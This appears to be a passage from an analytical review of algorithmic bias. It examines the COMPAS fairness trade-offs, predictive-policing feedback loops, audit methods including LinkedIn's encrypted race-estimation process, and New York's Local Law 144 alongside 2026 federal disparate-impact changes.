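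A court could equalize the false positive rates, but Chouldechova calculates that if precision for Black defendants also had to match precision for white defendants, the score would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to give up equal precision, for example by setting different cutoffs for the two groups. But then two defendants with the same score could be treated differently because of their race.

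Leaving the gap in false positive rates alone also does harm. Chouldechova's formula multiplies the penalty added by a flag by that gap. If a flag adds a year to a sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about 11 weeks more on average than white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability. They started from three conditions that all sound fair:

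- In each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. This is called calibration.
- Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

No method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its reoffenders, and y the average score of everyone else in it. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, then p must be the same as well. The exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1, y is 0, and the left-hand fraction is undefined. The proof applies to scores from any source, so judges who estimate risk in their heads face the same conflict.

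### What is left of "extreme systematic bias"

Osoba and Welser write that ProPublica found "extreme systematic bias" in COMPAS. Their reference list omits work by Northpointe, Flores and colleagues, and Kleinberg and colleagues, as well as the October 2016 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, all of which was public by the time their report appeared in April 2017.

The word "systematic" is accurate, because the gap in false positive rates appears at every cutoff and differences in age and criminal record do not fully explain it. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The odds were still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

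The evidence they give does not justify the word "extreme." To justify it, they would have needed to compare the gap with the one that an accurate score would produce at the same base rates. The false positive rate may also be the wrong measure. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One problem is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If Broward County's police began arresting many more Black people for trivial offenses, most of them would score low and not reoffend, so the Black false positive rate would fall without COMPAS becoming fairer to anyone.

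Osoba and Welser's case against COMPAS would have been stronger if they had applied their own standard for policing, that enforcement should be proportional to crime. Black defendants in the sample were rearrested at 1.3 times the rate of white defendants, but COMPAS flagged them 1.7 times as often. A cutoff can produce this disparity even when the score is well calibrated, because a modest difference in average risk can put many more members of one group above the cutoff.

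The most serious doubt about COMPAS is over how reoffending was measured. Everyone in the dispute used arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the defendant. Chouldechova points out that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so many people counted as not having reoffended may have done so without being caught.

If 75% of both groups reoffended, and police caught 68% of the Black reoffenders but only 52% of the white ones, the records would show rearrest rates of 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County. A score that predicted arrest equally well for both races would then overstate Black defendants' risk of reoffending relative to white defendants', and the test that Flores and colleagues ran would not reveal it. The reoffending and capture rates in this example are invented, and the Broward data cannot show whether the real ones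 are similar. But the replies to ProPublica do not answer this objection, and it is closer to Osoba and Welser's argument about data than the error rates they quote.

### The policing simulation

Their simulation models how such records arise, using two groups with the same crime rate and a police force too small to respond to every crime. A "vigilance" setting for each group determines how likely the police are to find and prosecute a crime there. After each round, the system raises vigilance where it perceives more criminality, where it has recorded more enforcement, or both. One group starts with higher vigilance. Over 20 rounds, the gap between the two groups' enforcement rates keeps widening, and the growing number of records appears to justify the extra attention.

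Osoba and Welser call the updating rule "mathematically reasonable" but publish no equations, and the result depends heavily on the rule. Suppose that patrols start out split 55 to 45 between two areas with equal crime, and that police record crime in proportion to the patrols they send. The first area's share of patrols then develops as follows:

| What the next split follows | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
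|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded crime | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Recorded crime times current patrols | 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| Recorded crime divided by current patrols | 55% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under the first rule, the area keeps its undeserved extra patrols forever, so the algorithm inherits the bias in its data. The second rule widens the gap because it counts patrols twice, once in the records they generate and again as a multiplier. The third corrects for patrols and removes the gap immediately. The starting gap therefore comes from the data, but the designer's choice of rule makes it grow. A police chief without a computer could produce the same spiral by repeatedly sending more officers wherever arrests were rising.

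### Feedback loops

Lum and Isaac (2016) had already tried something similar with real data. In *To predict and serve?*, they used the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur. The algorithm is modeled on earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted crime rate nearby. They fed it drug crime records from Oakland, California, and compared its predictions with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys. According to The Markup (2021), the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods.

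A critic whose reply appears in the AI Incident Database objected that the exercise was hypothetical, since PredPol does not predict drug crimes and Oakland was not using it this way. That is a fair objection to treating the result as a finding about PredPol's customers, but it matters less for the mechanism. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human rights research group that published the work, addresses a different concern, that the researchers' estimates of drug use might be wrong. It argues that even representative data would become unrepresentative once the algorithm directed patrols and police found extra crime where it sent them.

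*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the mathematics that Osoba and Welser left out. Its model is an urn of red and black balls, one color for each of two areas. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes in.

When the two areas have equal crime rates, the red share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 55 red balls and 45 black ones, it usually ends up between 45% and 65%, with an average of 55%, so the system does not reliably reach an even split. When the rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the area with more crime.

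The drift can be very slow, though. In the simplest version of the urn, starting from equal numbers of balls, it would take about 17 billion recorded crimes for every starting ball to reach a 90 to 10 split. The drift is much faster if the system discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues added this feature to the urn and simulated 1,000 days using figures from two Oakland areas. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them.

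The source of the crime records also matters. Police discover some crimes on patrol and learn of others from residents, whose reports do not depend directly on where police patrol. If both kinds of record count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too high. This assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, which they may not. Still, the result suggests that runaway feedback is a bigger danger for drug offenses, which police mostly have to find themselves, than for burglaries.

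Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two areas, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other. This has the same effect as dividing recorded crime by patrols. It only filters what goes into the program, so a police department could apply it without seeing the vendor's code. In their simulations it brought patrols close to the true crime rates, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy. It would not correct for officers making arrests more readily in one area than in the other, because it adjusts only for where they spend their time.

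### Field evidence

Los Angeles offers evidence from actual patrols. In the underlying trial, which CEBCP's *Micro Places* summarizes, some patrols followed an algorithm's predictions and others followed hot spots chosen by human crime analysts. Jeffrey Brantingham, George Mohler and a colleague later compared the arrests that resulted. They found no statistically significant evidence of racial bias, according to CPO Magazine's *Does Predictive Policing Really Result in Biased Arrests?*

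This counts against the idea that switching to an algorithm quickly makes arrests more lopsided. It provides little evidence about inherited bias, because the algorithm was compared with human analysts and not with an unbiased allocation of patrols. If the analysts and the algorithm had both picked up the same bias from police records, the arrests would have looked alike. Brantingham and Mohler also helped run the original trial, and several of the researchers who ran it had a financial stake in PredPol, as R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* points out. Independent checks have been rare because, as The Markup notes, the companies have not released their raw data.

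In The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, Lum and Isaac ask whether predictive policing would reduce crime even with unbiased data. Atlanta reported that crime fell by 8% and 9% in the two zones where it tried PredPol in 2013, and the Los Angeles researchers found a modest reduction. But R Street concludes that the benefits shrink as the tests get stricter. RAND itself ran one of the first controlled trials, in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime.

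## The proposed remedies and the authors' later work

Ensign and colleagues' correction to patrol records is a technical fix for biased data. Osoba and Welser discuss several other technical fixes in the 2017 report but doubt that such fixes will be enough. They also want algorithms that can reason about causes, a more skeptical public, disclosure when an algorithm has shaped a decision, and more diverse developers. Above all, they favor audits that judge an algorithm by its results.

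### Statistical repairs

One remedy they cite, from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, is to define how similar any two people are for the purpose of a decision, then require the algorithm to treat similar people similarly. The hard part is writing the definition. If two applicants have equal grades but one went to a much worse school, someone still has to decide whether they are equally qualified.

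Michael Feldman and colleagues change the input data instead, while keeping everyone's rank within their own group. A Black applicant who outscored 80% of Black applicants would get the same adjusted score as a white applicant who outscored 80% of white applicants. Simon DeDeo changes the output so that it is statistically independent of the protected attribute.

Such repairs often reduce accuracy, and the loss can be large when groups really do differ. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 300 of the 1,000 in another. A perfect predictor would flag those 800 people. If it had to flag 400 in each group, it would miss 100 reoffenders in the first and wrongly flag 100 people in the second. DeDeo's approach also conflicts with Osoba and Welser's standard for policing, which lets enforcement differ between groups when their crime rates differ, and they do not say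 which should take priority.

Hiring adds a legal obstacle, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores by race.

### McCleskey v. Kemp

In the longer term, Osoba and Welser hope for algorithms that can report what caused a decision. They illustrate the need with *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the Supreme Court upheld the death sentence of Warren McCleskey, a Black man convicted of killing a white police officer in Georgia. The defense relied on a study of about 230 variables by the law professor David Baldus and colleagues.

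According to Osoba and Welser, the study found that race multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3 in otherwise comparable cases. They don't say whose race, and most readers would probably assume the defendant's. According to the Court's opinion, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing Black people, while Black defendants were 1.1 times as likely to be sentenced to death as other defendants.

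(Osoba and Welser are right to speak of odds, where the Court wrote "times as likely". Multiplying the odds by 4.3 turns a 10% chance of a death sentence into 32%, and a 50% chance into 81%.)

The omission matters for anyone designing an audit. Before any statistical adjustment, 7% of white defendants in the study and 4% of Black defendants received a death sentence. An auditor who compared only these rates would have concluded that Georgia's courts were harsher on white defendants. The disparity by the victim's race was much larger, at 11% against 1%, but an auditor had to know to make that comparison.

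The Court assumed the study was statistically valid but ruled against McCleskey, five to four, because he had not proved that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. Osoba and Welser conclude that algorithms need tools for tracing the causes of individual decisions, especially where results differ by group.

Unlike with a jury, an investigator can change the victim's race in an algorithm's input, run the program again and see whether the answer changes. The test will miss discrimination that works through proxy variables, unless the investigator changes those too. It also cannot establish purpose, which an algorithm does not have, so better causal tools alone would not meet the Court's objection.

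### Audits, skepticism and restraint

Osoba and Welser see three ways to respond to unregulated algorithms. They think avoiding algorithms is probably impossible, given how much data people now have to make sense of. Publishing the code is of limited help, because a modern neural network may be too complex to interpret even when everything about it is public. The remaining option is to audit what the algorithm does, an approach they take from Christian Sandvig and colleagues. They argue that we can judge software by what it does, just as we usually judge people by their actions without access to their thoughts.

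Auditing outputs is practical because an auditor can test a product without seeing a company's trade secrets. But Baldus's study, in effect an output audit of Georgia's courts, failed to persuade the Supreme Court. An auditor must also choose a measure of fairness, and the dispute over COMPAS showed how far reasonable measures can conflict.

Osoba and Welser think some informed skepticism would be enough to weaken automation bias, and they do not expect the public to learn how algorithms work. Their example is SketchFactor, an app that used crowdsourced reports to score how "sketchy" a neighborhood was. People did not need to inspect the code to object that the scores would probably encode old prejudices about neighborhoods. Osoba and Welser also suggest that more diverse teams of developers could be more sensitive to disparate impact, but they offer no evidence for this.

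Osoba and Welser warn that the risk of error and bias will continue as long as artificial agents grow in importance and "remain unregulated". But they also ask for "a healthy dose of regulatory restraint", because any remedy pushes algorithms toward somebody's values and society has not agreed on whose values those should be. Welser was more definite in an interview with Herold for Education Week, saying it was too early to regulate educational software or require disparate-impact tests across the board. He wanted developers to agree first on when to test: "Is it when 300 children use your product? Or 100,000 children?"

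The answer depends partly on how many users a program has. Suppose that a program wrongly holds back 10% of children, and that a minority group makes up a tenth of its users. With 300 users, the group has 30 children and the standard error of its estimated rate is about 5.5 percentage points, so a test could easily miss a rate twice as high as everyone else's. With 100,000 users, the standard error is 0.3 points. Testing very early could therefore give false reassurance, which supports Welser's caution about timing. This problem is not a reason to exempt products that already have 100,000 users from required tests.

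### Appeals to human judgment

In the 2018 RAND commentary, Osoba gave people a larger role. He called for human oversight of sensitive decisions, disclosure to anyone subject to an automated decision, and a right to appeal to a human. He still doubted that top-down government regulation was feasible or desirable, though he mentioned the European Union's new right to know about and challenge automated decisions. He used face recognition as his main example of why these safeguards were needed. Commercial systems misidentified fewer than 1% of light-skinned men but almost 35% of dark-skinned women, and the people they misidentified had no recourse.

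Human oversight helps only if the overseer can resist bad advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people who screened résumés for 16 occupations alongside a simulated AI. Participants who had no AI advice, or unbiased advice, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants favored the same group up to 90% of the time. Some could still be influenced even when they thought the AI's recommendations were poor.

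This weakens the hope that skepticism will protect people, although the participants were not hiring for a real employer and had nothing at stake. One intervention, taking an implicit association test before screening, raised by 13% the chance that participants chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. The effect is worthwhile but small compared with the influence of a strongly biased AI.

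Osoba's own research moved toward the same problem. In 2019 he led a RAND report, *Algorithmic Equity*, which examined car insurance, recruitment and criminal justice. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) argued that researchers concentrate too much on individual algorithms and too little on the institutions that use them, because a fair algorithm does not guarantee a fair system. Their example was child welfare, where staff can override a screening tool's score.

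Suppose that a tool flags 200 families in each of two groups with identical risks, and that staff override 10% of the flags in one group and 40% in the other. The agency investigates 180 families in the first group and 120 in the second, but an audit of the scores alone would miss this disparity. Overrides can reduce a disparity as well as create one, so an auditor needs to examine the final decisions along with the scores.

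### How LinkedIn estimates race to measure bias

By 2024 Osoba was working at LinkedIn, the professional networking site, where auditing faced a more basic obstacle. A company cannot compare results by race if it does not know its users' race. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) report in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* that only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members had given their race in a voluntary survey. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't.

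The researchers rejected two ways around this. Guessing race from members' affiliations was unreliable and would have meant assigning people a race. Statistically correcting the survey for who chose to answer got the direction of bias right, but they did not trust the size of the estimates.

They settled on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from research on health disparities. It starts with the racial makeup of everyone in the US census who has a given surname, then updates those proportions using the person's ZIP code:

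Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r) / Σ Pr(r′ | s) × Pr(g | r′)

Here r is one of six racial or ethnic categories, s is the surname and g is the location. The denominator sums over all six categories so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are white, 30% are Black and 10% are from other groups, and that a ZIP code is home to 8 in every 100,000 Black Americans but only 1 in every 100,000 people from each of the other groups. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate for the ZIP code gives weights of 0.6, 2.4 and 0.1, so someone with that surname and ZIP code has a 77% chance of being Black and a 19% chance of being white. Location can outweigh the name. In Badrinarayanan and colleagues' mock data, a person named Johnson in a Puerto Rican ZIP code has an 89% chance of being Hispanic.

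The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group, which is often untrue. Badrinarayanan and colleagues point out that Asian Americans named Kim are more common in places such as Los Angeles's Koreatown.

LinkedIn uses the probabilities as weights rather than converting them into a single label. The person in the example counts as 0.77 of a person in the average for Black members and 0.19 in the average for white members. LinkedIn thus looks for discrimination with the same kind of proxy inference that Osoba and Welser warned about in 2017.

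The inference is still sensitive, so LinkedIn splits the work between two of its own teams. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The testing team randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers, so that nobody can be sure of any one person's answer. It combines them with the BISG estimates and blurs the most confident probabilities.
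2. It encrypts the member IDs and probabilities, deletes the readable copy and sends the encrypted table to the product team, which runs the AI system under test.
3. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and returns them. It also sends its own encrypted IDs and performance data.
4. The testing team adds its own layer of encryption to those IDs. The order of the two layers makes no difference, so a member's ID now looks the same in both tables. The team matches the rows and deletes the IDs.
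5. The testing team decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to weight the performance data. That data remains encrypted throughout, because the encryption method allows addition and multiplication by known numbers.
6. The product team decrypts only the group totals, which are enough to calculate each group's average.

Members can opt out, and both teams destroy their encryption keys after each session.

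### What LinkedIn's tests found

Osoba and colleagues report results for two ranking systems, the first of which ranks members. To test it, they combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared it with everyone else, because six separate groups would have left too few pairs to compare. The test compares neighbors in the ranking by how relevant each turned out to be. If members of one group regularly prove more relevant than members of the other group ranked just above them, the system has ranked them too low. The researchers found no significant sign of this in the top six ranks.

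The second system recommends items to members, and the researchers compared how well it ranked them for viewers in all six racial categories. They classified the bias as low because the confidence intervals overlapped. But every group's score was below 80% of the score for the full test population. The researchers think the most likely reason is that the test left out members abroad, whom the census tables do not cover, and residents of some states with restrictive privacy laws. The system may therefore have treated the groups alike within a sample that does not represent LinkedIn's users very well.

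These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they first appear, because uncertain estimates of race make real gaps look smaller. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of group A and 10% of group B. Half the people have an 80% chance of being in A, and the other half have an 80% chance of being in B. Even if those probabilities are exactly right, the averages weighted by them are 16.8% for A and 13.2% for B, so the 10-point gap appears to be only 3.6 points. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this effect and note that their confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the race estimates.

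Checking whether intervals overlap is also a lenient test. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the estimates differ by about 3.9 standard errors, whereas a direct test of the difference between two independent estimates requires a difference of about 2.8.

The researchers tested the encrypted arithmetic on 40,000 synthetic searches with known answers and found it accurate to within 0.0003. The system shows that a large company can run this kind of audit without building a permanent database of its users' race. However, the company was testing its own products, whereas Airbnb and Meta brought outside parties into similar projects.

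Welser discussed bias on a podcast in 2018 and later moved to Lotic.ai, where he argued that people should control their own data. He appears to have made no public statement on algorithmic bias since then.

### When the law requires an audit

New York City has tried an approach that Welser thought premature in 2017. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers who use such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

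The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the software. Employers also decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough role to be covered. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody outside a company can tell whether the law applied to it, so the missing reports and notices do not prove that the other employers broke the law.

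In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The law is a poor test of whether audits reduce bias, because so few employers seem to have carried them out. It is better evidence that a duty to audit achieves little when companies decide whether it applies to them and the regulator rarely checks. LinkedIn's method would not have helped employers comply, because the city's guidance does not allow auditors to use inferred race.

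Federal enforcement has moved in the opposite direction. The Justice Department opinion of June 2026 lists aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores among the job-related tools that employers may use even if results differ by group. The Transportation Department rescinded part of its disparate-impact rules the same month, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and now treats school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

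According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected that the EEOC would take final action to withdraw its hiring guidelines in November 2026 and that the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027. It is unclear whether the rule was final by early December. The withdrawal would not bind other agencies that use the same guidelines.

Private lawsuits and claims under state law remain possible, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes employers' uncertainty about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that finds a disparity may create evidence for a private lawsuit, while one that corrects it by taking race into account risks a claim of intentional discrimination.

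Outsiders may also find audits harder to carry out. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports employers file on the demographic makeup of their workforces. Without them, the agency would lose a routine way to spot employers whose hiring results deserve a closer look.
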